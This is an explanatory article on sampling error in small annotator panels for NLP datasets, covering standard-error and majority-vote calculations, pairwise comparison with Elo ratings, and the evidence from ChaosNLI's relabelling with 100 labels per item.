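# Sampling Error When Few Annotators Label Each Item

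## What is a small annotator panel meant to measure?

Developers train and test many AI systems on examples that people have labelled. To build software that detects toxic comments, for example, a company pays people to mark comments as toxic or not. Suppose three people read one comment and two mark it toxic. The comment is an item, the three readers are annotators (also called raters, labellers or crowdworkers), and together they form the panel for that item. The makers of the dataset usually combine the three labels into one aggregated label, which is "toxic" by majority vote or 0.67 by averaging. K is the number of labels per item, here three, and N is the number of items in the dataset.

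When two out of three annotators give a comment the same label, the result describes only those three people. People who train a filter on the label generally want it to represent a much larger group, such as the users of a platform or the adults of a country. This group is the target population. Population opinion is the result the comment would get if every member of the target population labelled it, expressed either as an average or as the full spread of labels. Since nobody can ask everyone, the panel is used to estimate population opinion. How well it does so depends partly on the label's purpose.

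### Correct answers and opinions

Some items have a correct answer, and each label is a noisy measurement of it. An annotator who marks "learn" as a noun has made a mistake, and the other annotators are there to outvote it. But people can also read a comment carefully, understand the question and still disagree. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, calls such plausible differences human label variation and reserves the word "error" for things like lapses of attention. Plank argues that a single correct label makes sense where people largely agree, as on whether an image contains a bird, but often makes no sense for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, cite work on image labelling in which annotators disagreed even about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

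Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset makers should choose one of two aims and state it. In descriptive annotation, dataset makers ask annotators for their own views, and the dataset works like a very detailed survey. A researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech needs this kind. In prescriptive annotation, dataset makers write one view into the guidelines and ask annotators to apply it, which is what a social media company needs if it wants to enforce its content policy.

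The two-to-one vote on the toxic comment means different things in the two cases. If the annotators were applying guidelines, either someone misapplied them or the guidelines didn't settle the case. The makers can correct the label or rewrite the rule, and the dissenting vote then no longer matters. If the annotators were giving their own views, the dissenter may have made no mistake. The three votes are then a sample from a divided population, and they are weak evidence of how many people hold each view. A random panel of three would vote two-to-one for "toxic" about 29% of the time if 40% of people found the comment toxic, and about 24% of the time if 90% did. The dissenter may also have clicked the wrong button, and Röttger and colleagues concede that descriptive annotation gives no easy way to tell a real difference of belief from a mistake.

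They ran an experiment to show the contrast. From an existing hate speech dataset they took 200 Twitter posts, every one of which had split its original panel of three. They then recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and assigned them at random to three groups of 20. All the groups labelled the same posts:

- One group answered whether they personally felt the post was hateful. Average agreement was 73.9%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. (Kappa corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance: 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.)
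- Another group decided whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to hand. Agreement was 93.7% and kappa 0.78.
- A control group got the same question about criteria, but only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement was 72.5% and kappa 0.15.

Posts that had all divided a panel two to one came close to consensus under detailed rules and stayed divided when people gave their own opinions. (Röttger and colleagues chose posts with a record of disagreement, so the percentages don't measure how divided people are over posts in general.) The control group is arguably the most useful of the three. Its members were given a definition and asked about criteria rather than their feelings, but they agreed no more than the people who gave personal opinions. A dataset whose makers supplied a paragraph of definition and then took a majority vote may therefore be a small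 opinion poll, even if they didn't intend it to be one.

Detailed guidelines do not always work this well. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the documentation of a 2023 dataset by Haber and colleagues, who had 14 screened and trained annotators label 15,000 comments as online attacks or not. The annotators had extensive guidelines and were told to apply them instead of their own beliefs. Each comment got three labels. All three agreed on 49.4% of the comments, and the rest split two to one. Two annotators therefore agreed about 66% of the time, which is lower than in the group whom Röttger and colleagues asked for personal opinions. The comparison is rough because the comments and annotators were different, but it suggests that a dataset's stated aim is a poor guide to how much opinion its labels contain.

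### How many labels an item usually gets

Korn and Welty (2026), of Google Research, write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that most researchers settle for one to five labels per item. They give no count, but the description fits nine of the eleven older English datasets of abusive language that Röttger and colleagues reviewed. Seven of these had about three labels per item or at most three, and two had five. The remaining two datasets, both by Sap and colleagues, had up to 641 labels per item, but the 641 annotators labelled only 15 posts.

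The case for small panels of paid non-experts goes back at least to 2008. By then, trained experts had built many of the standard language datasets at great expense, and Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested whether Mechanical Turk workers could do the same work. They collected ten labels per item on five language tasks. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were, and the 7,000 ratings cost two dollars. Snow and colleagues averaged the ratings of one to ten workers and found that it took four workers, on average, for the averaged ratings to agree with expert judgement as well as a single expert's did.

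That average covers a wide range. Two workers were enough to match an expert on anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear. Snow and colleagues scored everyone against other experts, which makes sense if each item has a correct answer. This approach can work very well. When workers picked the sense of the word "president" in 177 passages, their majority differed from the reference label once, and the reference label was wrong. But because the study compared workers only with experts, its finding that four non-experts equal one expert doesn't show how close four people come to the average opinion of a population.

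Cost also keeps panels small, since labeling an item a second time costs as much as labeling a new one. For a 2026 study, Kunilovskaya and colleagues built a reference set of 72 items, each with two independent labels, and brought in a third person when discussion didn't settle a disagreement. They put the cost at about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 an item.

The main study by Kunilovskaya and colleagues is an audit of reporting in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. It covers 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers gave the number of labels per item for 68.9% of tasks in 2018–2021 and for 63.2% in 2022–2025. This fall is weak evidence of a change, because a language model extracted the data and matched the human reference labels only 69% of the time on this question. Over the same period, the share of tasks for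 which papers gave the total number of annotators rose from 49.5% to 68.4%. The audit also found 336 tasks that settled disagreements by majority vote and only 14 that kept the distribution of labels as the final label.

It matters which of the two numbers a paper gives. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, survey datasets whose makers released disaggregated labels, meaning every individual label and not only the aggregated one. Three of the datasets in their survey are Kumar and colleagues' collection of social media comments, a set of tweets called MultiDomain-Agreement, and a set of tweets about Brexit. Here they are next to the two datasets described above:

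| Dataset | Items | Annotators in all | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues (2021), toxic comments | 107,620 | 17,280 | 5 |
| MultiDomain-Agreement (2021), offensive tweets | 10,000 | over 800 | 5 |
| Haber and colleagues (2023), online attacks | 15,000 | 14 | 3 |
| Brexit tweets (2021), hate speech | 1,120 | 6 | 6 |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues, reference set | 72 | 12 | 2, plus a third for disputes |

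The error on one item and the error on a whole dataset are different quantities, and having many annotators in total does much more to reduce the second. Each Brexit tweet has six labels, one more than each comment in Kumar and colleagues' dataset. But the same six people labelled all 1,120 tweets, three of them Muslim immigrants to the UK and three of them researchers with western backgrounds, so any peculiarities of those six affect the whole dataset. Kumar and colleagues' comments were labelled by different panels, whose quirks may cancel in an average over thousands of comments. The labels on any single comment still come from only five people.

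### Three claims about small panels

Fleisig and colleagues make the case against small panels in one paragraph of a position paper. For the sake of argument they accept the traditional goal, a single label per item that ideally captures the opinion of the broader population, and they argue that current practice misses it anyway. The paragraph contains three claims:

- When a project recruits few annotators relative to the population, their mean rating tends to stray further from the one that the whole population would give.
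- When few annotators label each item, it becomes less likely that anyone with a relevant background is among them.
- Because there is often no limit on how much one person may label, a dataset may reflect only the opinions of its most prolific annotators.

Fleisig and colleagues cite two earlier studies for these claims, by Geva and colleagues (2019) and Narimanzadeh and colleagues (2023), but give no numbers. The claims are plausible, but how much they matter depends on how large the effects are.

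The accuracy of an average depends on how many people one asks, and hardly at all on what fraction of the population they make up. An average from three people is about as poor an estimate for a town of 50,000 as for a country of 50 million.

The claim about background applies to both aims of labelling. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of an annotator who belongs to the community a comment is about and knows its context better than the rest of the panel. If the comment has a correct reading, this annotator may be the only one to find it, and a majority vote will then discard the correct reading. If the labels are opinions, a panel without such people misses the views of those the comment affects most. The relevant backgrounds vary with the task. In an earlier hate speech study by Fleisig and colleagues, race helped predict disagreement but gender did not.

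The claim about prolific annotators concerns the dataset more than the individual item. Snow and colleagues had already observed in 2008 that a relatively small number of workers did a large part of the job in most Mechanical Turk projects, because workers could do as much or as little as they pleased. They worried about workers who were prolific and careless. Fleisig and colleagues' worry applies even if every prolific worker is conscientious, because each worker's labels still reflect only one person's opinions.

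### The luck of the draw and the makeup of the pool

A panel can miss population opinion for two reasons. The first is sampling error, the gap caused by chance in who was drawn. Suppose 40% of a country's adults would call a comment toxic. A panel of three adults drawn at random cannot match that figure, because the only possible results are 0, 33, 67 and 100%. About 35 in every 100 such panels would have a majority for "toxic", although most of the country disagrees. Sampling error varies from draw to draw and shrinks as the panel grows. Statisticians call its typical size the standard error. A panel of 3,000 adults would have very little sampling error.

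In practice, annotators come from the pool of people a project could recruit, not from all the adults of a country, and the pool may think differently. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew Research Center report which found that Mechanical Turk workers in the US were disproportionately white and young compared with the general population. Suppose that only 30% of the pool would call the comment toxic. The share in a panel of 3,000 from this pool would be very close to 30%, still about ten points below the country's 40%. That gap is selection bias. To reduce it, a project has to recruit different people or reweight its answers, and how large the bias tends to be has to be measured.

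Fleisig and colleagues rightly treat unrepresentative pools in a separate paragraph, because their three claims do not depend on a skewed pool. Even if the pool matched the country's population, three people drawn from it could easily miss the country's average, a panel of three would often include nobody from a small community, and a few workers could still supply most of the labels.

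## How far does a small panel's average stray from population opinion?

When each panel is a random draw from the target population, statisticians can calculate the typical size of the sampling error using only the panel's size and a measure of how much people's opinions differ.

### The standard error of a panel's average

Let μ be the average label that the whole population would give an item, and σ the standard deviation of those labels across people. One person picked at random typically gives a label about σ away from μ. Now pick K people independently and add up their labels. The variances of independent draws add (a variance is a squared standard deviation), so the total has a variance of Kσ². The panel's average is that total divided by K, and dividing a quantity by K divides its variance by K². This leaves σ²/K, whose square root is the standard error:

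$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

If people rate a comment's toxicity from 1 to 5 and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of the average is 0.69 points with three ratings and 0.54 points with five.

For yes/no labels, count yes as 1 and no as 0. The population average is then p, the share of people who say yes. A share p of the population lies 1 − p above this average and the rest lie p below it, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The standard error becomes:

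$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

| Labels per item (K) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

If 70% of people would call a comment toxic, the share of "toxic" votes in a random panel of five has a standard error of about 0.20. About two thirds of such panels cast three or four votes for "toxic", which puts them within ten points of the population figure. The other third miss by 30 points or more, with 17% of panels voting unanimously for "toxic" and 16% having a majority against it.

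Going from 5 labels to 20 halves the standard error. Because people's individual deviations partly cancel, the total deviation in a panel four times as large is typically only twice as large, and dividing it among four times as many people gives half the error. The benefit of each extra label therefore shrinks quickly. With p = 0.7, the second label reduces the standard error by 0.13 and the twenty-first reduces it by 0.0025. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes 36 labels for an item on which 90% of people agree, 84 if 70% agree, and 100 if people split evenly.

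Pollsters work with the same rule. They usually quote a margin of error, which is about two standard errors and should cover the truth 95% of the time. Gelman, in *How can a poll of only 1,004 Americans represent 260 million people*, puts the margin at 3 points for about 1,000 respondents, 6 points for 250 and 10 points for 100, and describes a 10-point margin as not so useful. The same formula gives about 44 points for five respondents. (With so few people the margin is only a rough guide, since a share can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%.)

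Gelman adds that real polls are off by more than their stated margin, partly because of selection bias. Pollsters can correct only for the differences they know about between respondents and the population. For example, nobody knows how many surly people there are or how their absence changes the results.

### Why the size of the population hardly matters

Fleisig and colleagues warn that averages can stray when the number of annotators is small "relative to the population size". This common wording is misleading, because the standard error depends only on K and σ.

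Strictly speaking, the formula is for a population so large that removing a few people makes no difference. If a project draws K different people from a population of M, the standard error has to be multiplied by the finite population correction:

$$\sqrt{\frac{M-K}{M-1}}$$

The correction is zero if the panel includes everyone, which makes sense because there is then nothing left to estimate. For a panel of five and an item with p = 0.7, it gives these results:

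| Population (M) | Correction | Standard error of five labels |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 1.000 | 0.2049 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.2045 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.2008 |
| 10 | 0.745 | 0.1528 |

Five labels from a village of 1,000 people estimate the village's average opinion about as precisely as 5.02 labels from a country of 300 million estimate the country's. The panel covers 0.5% of the village and less than 0.000002% of the country, but the standard error differs by only 0.0004.

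Macmillan's *Sampling from large populations*, a page from a statistics textbook, compares a random sample to a spoonful of soup. If the soup is well mixed, how much one can learn from a spoonful depends on the size of the spoon, not the size of the pot. The textbook's rule of thumb is that population size stops mattering once the population is at least 20 times the sample. At exactly 20 times, correcting for population size lowers the standard error by about 2.5%. For a panel of five, the rule requires a population of at least 100 people.

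Macmillan points out that a survey of political views among Arizona State University's 67,500 undergraduates needs as many respondents as a survey of all American adults to reach the same margin of error. Likewise, a project that labels comments for a small online community needs as many annotators as one for a large community to get the same precision. A small population reduces the error noticeably only if the panel is a sizeable part of it. If the target population were the 12 moderators of a forum, the standard error from asking five of them would be about a fifth lower than from asking five people in a very large population.

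Fleisig and colleagues cite two studies on this point. One of them, *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023), correctly attributes the large random error to the very small number of responses that each item usually gets, without reference to the size of the population. Fleisig and colleagues' conclusion still holds with this correction, because a panel of three or five is small in absolute terms.

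### How often a majority vote returns the minority view

When a dataset keeps only the majority label, the natural measure of error is the chance that the panel's majority differs from the population's.

Suppose 60% of the population would say yes to an item. A random panel of three returns "no" in two cases:

- All three say no. The probability is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064.
- Exactly one says yes. The probability is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096 for each of the three people who could be the one, or 0.288 in all.

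Together these make 0.352, so the panel returns the minority view 35% of the time. A single annotator would do so 40% of the time. For any odd K, the same reasoning gives a sum over every number of yes votes j that falls short of a majority:

$$P(\text{minority view}) = \sum_{j=0}^{(K-1)/2} \binom{K}{j} p^j (1-p)^{K-j}$$

| Population majority | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 11 | K = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
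| 55% | 45% | 43% | 41% | 37% | 16% |
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 2% |
| 70% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

For the item with a 60% majority, going from three labels to five raises the labeling cost by two thirds and lowers the error rate from 35% to 32%. The improvement is slow because the population's share is only ten points above half. A panel of three has a standard error of 28 points, so its share can easily fall below half by chance. Reducing the standard error to five points, half the ten-point lead, takes about 100 people.

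Even a large panel is unreliable when the population is almost evenly split. If 51% of the population says yes, a panel of 101 has a "no" majority 42% of the time. This error arguably matters little, since such a population barely has a majority view. Small panels do best on items where nearly everyone agrees, which is also where a panel is least necessary.

*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) uses sums of this kind for items that have a correct answer. It replaces p in the formula above with an annotator's chance of giving the correct class, and it combines two such sums when annotators fall into a more reliable and a less reliable group. Mistakes take the place of dissenting opinions, but the arithmetic hardly changes.

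### Where the differences between people come from

The standard error takes σ as given. Narimanzadeh and colleagues build a model of what produces it. They describe a comment as a long list of observable features X, such as how often it uses profanity. Each rater gives every feature a weight ω, and the weighted sum is the strength of toxicity that this rater perceives:

$$\theta = \sum_k X_k \omega_k$$

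Everyone reads the same comment, so its features are the same for all raters, but raters weight them differently. One person may count profanity heavily and another hardly at all. Narimanzadeh and colleagues take the population mean of θ as the truth about the comment, and liken this to the US Supreme Court's 1957 test for obscenity, which relied on an imagined average person applying community standards. They call the standard deviation of θ across people the ambiguity in perception.

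A yes/no label also depends on how strong the comment must seem before the rater calls it toxic. Two raters with different thresholds can therefore perceive the same strength and give opposite labels.

Votes are less informative when people's thresholds for calling a comment toxic vary more. Suppose that perceptions and thresholds both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that thresholds average zero. Then 60% of people will call a comment with a mean strength of 0.18 toxic. If the standard deviation of the thresholds rises to 2 while perceptions stay the same, only 53% will, and a panel of three will return the minority view 45% of the time instead of 35%.

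### Does majority voting push the estimate away from the population?

Narimanzadeh and colleagues also claim that majority voting moves the estimated mean further from the population's, because it discards the labels of people with less popular opinions. A panel of three that splits two to one loses a third of its labels, and a large panel can lose nearly half. Fleisig and colleagues repeat the claim, but it is true only for some uses of the label.

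Suppose someone uses majority-vote labels to estimate a share, such as how much toxicity people perceive. Take many items that 60% of people would call toxic. The averages of panels of three centre on 0.60, but 65% of their majority votes are "toxic", which is five percentage points too high. The figure rises to 68% for panels of five, 75% for panels of 11 and 98% for panels of 101, because a larger panel's majority is more likely to match the population's, and the vote doesn't record the size of that majority.

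Taking a majority vote also increases the error on a single item. The vote can only be 0 or 1, so with three annotators and a population share of 0.60, its typical (root-mean-square) distance from that share is 0.48. The typical distance is 0.28 for the average of the same three labels and 0.49 for a single label. Publishing only the majority vote of three labels therefore measures shares hardly better than collecting one label per item.

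This result doesn't hold for every item. If 95% of people agree and one person in a panel of three dissents, the average drops to 0.67 while the majority vote stays at 1, which is closer to the true value of 0.95. The typical error on such an item is 0.10 for the vote and 0.13 for the average. The two methods are equally accurate when about 91% of people agree.

Now suppose the label should give the population's majority view, as a platform might want when it must either remove a comment or leave it up. For an item that 60% of the population considers toxic, the right label is "toxic". A single annotator gives that label 60% of the time and a majority vote of three gives it 65% of the time, and the rate approaches 100% as the panel grows. Discarding the minority's labels does no harm here, because averaging the three labels and rounding to the nearest whole number would give the same answer.

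### Comparing items instead of voting on them

As an alternative to voting, Narimanzadeh and colleagues show raters two items and ask which is stronger, for example which of two comments is more toxic. Raters' personal thresholds then don't affect the answer, because nobody has to decide how much toxicity counts as toxic. Separate yes/no votes are also a poor way to order items. If 80% of people would call one comment toxic and 60% another, two independent panels of three put them in the right order only 54% of the time. The panels tie 30% of the time and reverse the order 15%.

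To turn many comparisons into scores, Narimanzadeh and colleagues use the Elo system, which is best known from chess. Every item starts with a rating of zero, and each comparison counts as a match. Before a match between items A and B, the system predicts A's chance of winning from their ratings R:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the match, A's rating changes by k(S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and k sets the largest possible change. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With k = 32, the winner of a match between equals gains 16 points. An item that is 400 points ahead has a 91% predicted chance of winning, so it gains 3 points if it wins and loses 29 if it loses. These changes cancel, so the average rating stays at zero, and the method labels every item above zero as toxic.

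They tested this on simulated people. The baseline simulation had 100 raters and 512 items, whose true strengths came from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. An item was truly toxic if its mean strength was above zero. Three raters voted on each item, and other simulated tasks supplied the comparisons. Each method's labels got an F1 score, which combines the share of items labelled toxic that were truly toxic with the share of truly toxic items that the method found (1 is perfect).

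The results depended on what kind of disagreement the simulation contained:

- When raters' thresholds varied more, comparisons gained on voting.
- When raters perceived the same item more differently, the two methods still did equally well for an equal number of tasks. Comparisons pulled ahead as their number grew, and the lead was larger when perceptions varied more.
- When raters had trouble telling similar items apart, comparisons generally did worse. A moderate amount of this trouble helped, because raters could declare a tie and the tie drew the two ratings together.
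- When a medium share of raters answered at random, comparisons held up better.

These differences reach about 0.2 in either direction on the charts, so the choice of method can matter a good deal. But the way Narimanzadeh and colleagues count effort favors the comparisons. With 1,536 votes and 1,536 comparisons, each item gets three votes but appears in six comparisons on average, and each comparison requires reading two items. The charts also go up to 12 comparisons per vote, while the voting panels stay at three people. Narimanzadeh and colleagues defend this by reporting that majority voting gains less from additional labels.

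The simulation doesn't test the claim about discarded votes. Perceptions and thresholds are both symmetric in the simulation, so a majority of the population labels an item "toxic" exactly when its mean strength is above zero. The F1 scores therefore measure how well each method identifies the population's majority view, and the claim is false for that target.

A more serious limitation is that Elo ratings only compare items within the dataset. An item of average toxicity for the dataset gets a rating of zero, so the method calls roughly half the items toxic even if all of them are harmless. This problem doesn't appear in the simulation because the average item and the average threshold are both at zero, so zero is the right cutoff. With real comments, someone would have to find the cutoff separately, and the ratings wouldn't show what share of people consider a given comment toxic.

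### What if opinion has two peaks?

Narimanzadeh and colleagues explicitly assume that opinion about an item has a single peak and a meaningful mean, and they acknowledge other work on opinion with several peaks. Their assumption is reasonable if people differ in many small ways in the weights they apply, but it fails if a comment divides people into camps.

Suppose everyone shares a toxicity threshold of zero, but 60% of people perceive a comment's strength as 0.5 and 40% perceive it as −2. The mean is −0.5, so the comment counts as not toxic under the simulation's rule, even though 60% of people would call it toxic. Larger voting panels would settle on "toxic". Comparisons wouldn't recover the mean either, because raters report which comment is stronger but not by how much. Against a comment that everyone places at zero, this one would win 60% of its matches and end up with a positive rating.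 When a population is divided like this, a project has to choose whether to estimate the mean strength or the majority view.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues also collected real comparisons from Mechanical Turk workers, who saw pairs drawn from 41 Twitter conversations related to climate change and chose the one whose participants disagreed more. Two workers judged each of the 820 possible pairs. The benchmark was the set of ratings from all 1,640 answers, so the exercise showed how quickly ratings from fewer comparisons approach those from the full set, but not how close either comes to population opinion. Together with the simulations, the results suggest that the number of random comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. Going from 512 items to 5,120 would then take about 14 times as many comparisons, compared with ten times as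 many votes, or 100 times as many comparisons if raters had to judge every pair.

### Are comparisons less noisy when real people make them?

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Mechanical Turk with 100 people each. They randomly assigned people either to give numbers or to say which item in a pair had the larger number. They then converted the first group's numbers into comparisons so that both groups' errors could be measured the same way. Direct comparisons had the lower error rate in all seven tasks and took less time. For distances between American cities, 17% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those derived from numbers. For counts of spelling mistakes, the error rates were closer, at 40% and 46%.

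Two of the tasks had no correct answer, which makes them closer to opinion labelling. When people judged advertising taglines, 29% of direct comparisons conflicted with one another, against 31% of converted scores. When they judged the relevance of search results, the figures were 22% and 27%. So direct comparisons had a fairly small advantage on these two tasks.

A comparison gives less information than a numerical estimate. When Shah and colleagues estimated the actual quantities from five workers at a time, comparisons roughly halved the squared error for city distances (0.17 against 0.33), but numerical estimates were slightly better for spelling mistakes. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers and using comparisons only if they are sufficiently less noisy.

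Their mathematics shows why collecting comparisons instead of scores doesn't remove the sampling error of small panels. If n scores are spread evenly over d items, the best achievable squared error per item is dσ²/n. This equals σ²/K, the square of the standard error, where K = n/d is the number of labels per item. Their bounds for comparisons shrink with n in the same way, but with a different noise level and different constants. Less noisy judgements reduce the error at any given n, but halving the root-mean-square error still takes about four times as many judgements.

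Recent studies with experts also favour comparisons. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess answers to 30 legal tasks, which a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Individual comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time, while scores based on a list of criteria matched it 54% of the time and took more than twice as long. Two other studies measured agreement between people. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of paintings, found higher agreement for comparisons than for ratings in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparing captions was faster than rating them and produced more consistent answers.

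None of these studies measured a population's views. Agreement is particularly weak evidence of those views, because people can agree that one comment is worse than another and still disagree about whether either is toxic.

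## What happens when small panels are checked against large ones?

The standard error applies to panels drawn at random from the target population, which real panels never quite are. To test how well small panels do in practice, researchers have had many more people label items from existing datasets and compared the new labels with the originals.

### One hundred new labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, compared small and large panels on natural language inference, a common test of language understanding. In this task, an annotator reads a context and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items and called the result ChaosNLI.

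Of these items, 3,113 came from the development sets of two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Developers use a development set to compare models while building them. Each item had five original labels, and the majority label served as the official answer. Nie and colleagues took only the items on which exactly three of the five labels matched that answer. The other 1,532 items were the whole development set of a related task, abductive inference, in which people pick the more likely of two explanations for how one event led to another. Each of these items had only one original label.

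Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't screen out careless workers by checking who disagreed with the rest. They tested workers on easy items instead, chosen because more than 95% of 50 people had agreed on them. Recruits from Mechanical Turk had to get five of these right, and 40% of recruits for SNLI and MNLI failed. Those who passed practised on 10 to 12 more easy items, with corrections, and about one in ten of the items they labelled afterwards was a hidden check. Anyone who scored below 75% or gave four wrong answers in a row had to stop, which removed another 14%. More than 1,600 people contributed to each of the three parts, typically spending 10 to 13 seconds on an item.

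| | SNLI | MNLI | Abductive task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with 100 new labels | 1,514 | 1,599 | 1,532 |
| Original labels per item | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Items whose majority label changed | 25.0% | 31.8% | 10.6% |
| The same, as a share of the whole development set | 3.8% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Items on which a second panel of 100 disagreed with the first | 6% | 14% | 3% |

The last row comes from a check in which 100 new people labelled 200 random items from each part. Even with 100 people on each panel, the two panels' majority labels differed for 14% of the MNLI items.

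### How much of the change is sampling error?

Some of these changes were bound to happen. In one SNLI item, the context describes a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement to be judged is that the person is falling to safety. The original panel voted three to two for entailment, while the 100 new labels split evenly between entailment and neutral. Five people drawn at random from an evenly divided population split three to two, in either direction, 62.5% of the time, so a different five could easily have voted three to two for neutral.

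The original vote on another SNLI item is harder to attribute to chance. A woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. The panel again voted three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new labels were neutral and 7 were entailment. If 7% of people would choose entailment, the probability that exactly three in a random panel of five do so is 10 × 0.07³ × 0.93², or about 0.3%.

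That figure makes the example look more decisive than it is. SNLI's development set has about 10,000 items. If half of them had a 93% consensus, about 15 would still get a three-to-two vote for the wrong label by chance. Nie and colleagues picked this item from the 378 whose majority changed, to illustrate such a change. A better test would be to count how many of the 378 have a new majority as lopsided as this one.

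A rough calculation gives the overall rate at which sampling error alone would change the majority label. Suppose each item has only two possible labels and the population's split varies evenly across items, so that a 10% share for one label is as common as a 50% or a 90% share. When a random panel of five votes three to two, the majority of the population then agrees with the two dissenters on 34% of items. This figure doesn't depend much on the assumed spread. It is about 31% if almost all items are close to unanimous and 36% if they cluster moderately around an even split.

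The observed rates of 25% and 32% are no higher than this, so chance could account for all of the changes in SNLI and MNLI. The same assumptions imply that two panels of 100 would disagree on about 11% of the items, and the observed figures were 6% and 14%. The calculation is crude, since the real task has three labels and the two leading ones may not start out equally likely to win. It also doesn't rule out other causes. But carelessness by the original annotators isn't needed to explain why a quarter or a third of the official answers changed.

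For the abductive task, the chance that a single random annotator gives the minority answer equals the minority's share of people. A minority of about 11% on an average item would therefore explain the 10.6% change rate.

The choice of items explains why the rates for SNLI and MNLI are so high. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) notes that ChaosNLI's selection rule skews its sample toward high disagreement. Three-to-two votes are also the most likely to be overturned by a different draw of people. Under the even-spread assumption, the population would disagree with a four-to-one vote only 11% of the time and with a unanimous vote less than 2% of the time. The figures for whole development sets, 3.8% and 5.1%, count all such items as unchanged because nobody relabelled them, so they probably underestimate how often the official answer is the minority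 view.

A smaller study, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), collected at least ten new annotations for each of 122 MNLI items. Twelve of these had received five identical labels the first time, and the researchers meant to use them to catch inattentive workers. All 12 kept their top label, but people gave sensible reasons for choosing others. In one item, the context is that wax models of river gods are on display in a museum, and the statement is that thousands of people come to see them. All five original annotators chose neutral. In the new data, neutral got 73% of the weight and entailment 23%, because some people reasoned that museums usually attract crowds. If 73% of a population would choose neutral, 21% of random panels of five would choose it unanimously.

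### Did the new panels answer the same question?

Differences between the old and new labels may also reflect changes in procedure, not just sampling error. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) identify one such change in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*. The makers of SNLI and MNLI assumed that both sentences in an item describe the same scene, but ChaosNLI's annotators were not explicitly told to assume this. This change can make a large difference to the labels. For example, one SNLI item pairs a race car starting up in front of a crowd with a man driving down a lonely road. All five original annotators chose contradiction, which is right if the sentences describe the same scene. If they describe different scenes, the label should probably be neutral.

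Chen and colleagues examined 500 ChaosNLI items from SNLI and 500 from MNLI. In 47% of the SNLI items and 46% of the MNLI items, it was unclear whether the sentences refer to the same thing. The new majority label was neutral more often on these items than on the rest. This fits a change in how people understood the task, but the study doesn't show how many majorities changed for this reason.

The headphones item doesn't obviously depend on that ambiguity, since both sentences plausibly describe the same woman. How strictly annotators read "definitely correct" matters more there, because a person can wear headphones in silence. ChaosNLI's workers had passed a test and practised on items with agreed answers, and they were corrected whenever they differed from those answers, so they may have learned to apply the definitions strictly. But a general shift towards neutral can't explain every reversal.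 On an MNLI item about whether a man cocking his pistols was preparing to fire, the original panel voted three to two for neutral, but 94 of the 100 new labels were entailment.

### Small panels drawn from large ones

Researchers can form small panels by drawing labels at random from a large panel. Because the procedure is the same for both, any difference between them must come from which annotators were drawn.

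Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, drew 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 of the 100 labels on each ChaosNLI item from SNLI and MNLI. With five labels, the shares of the less popular answers differed from their shares among all 100 by 9.7 percentage points on average. With ten labels, the average difference was 6.8 points, close to the 6.9 that the square-root rule behind the standard error predicts from the five-label figure.

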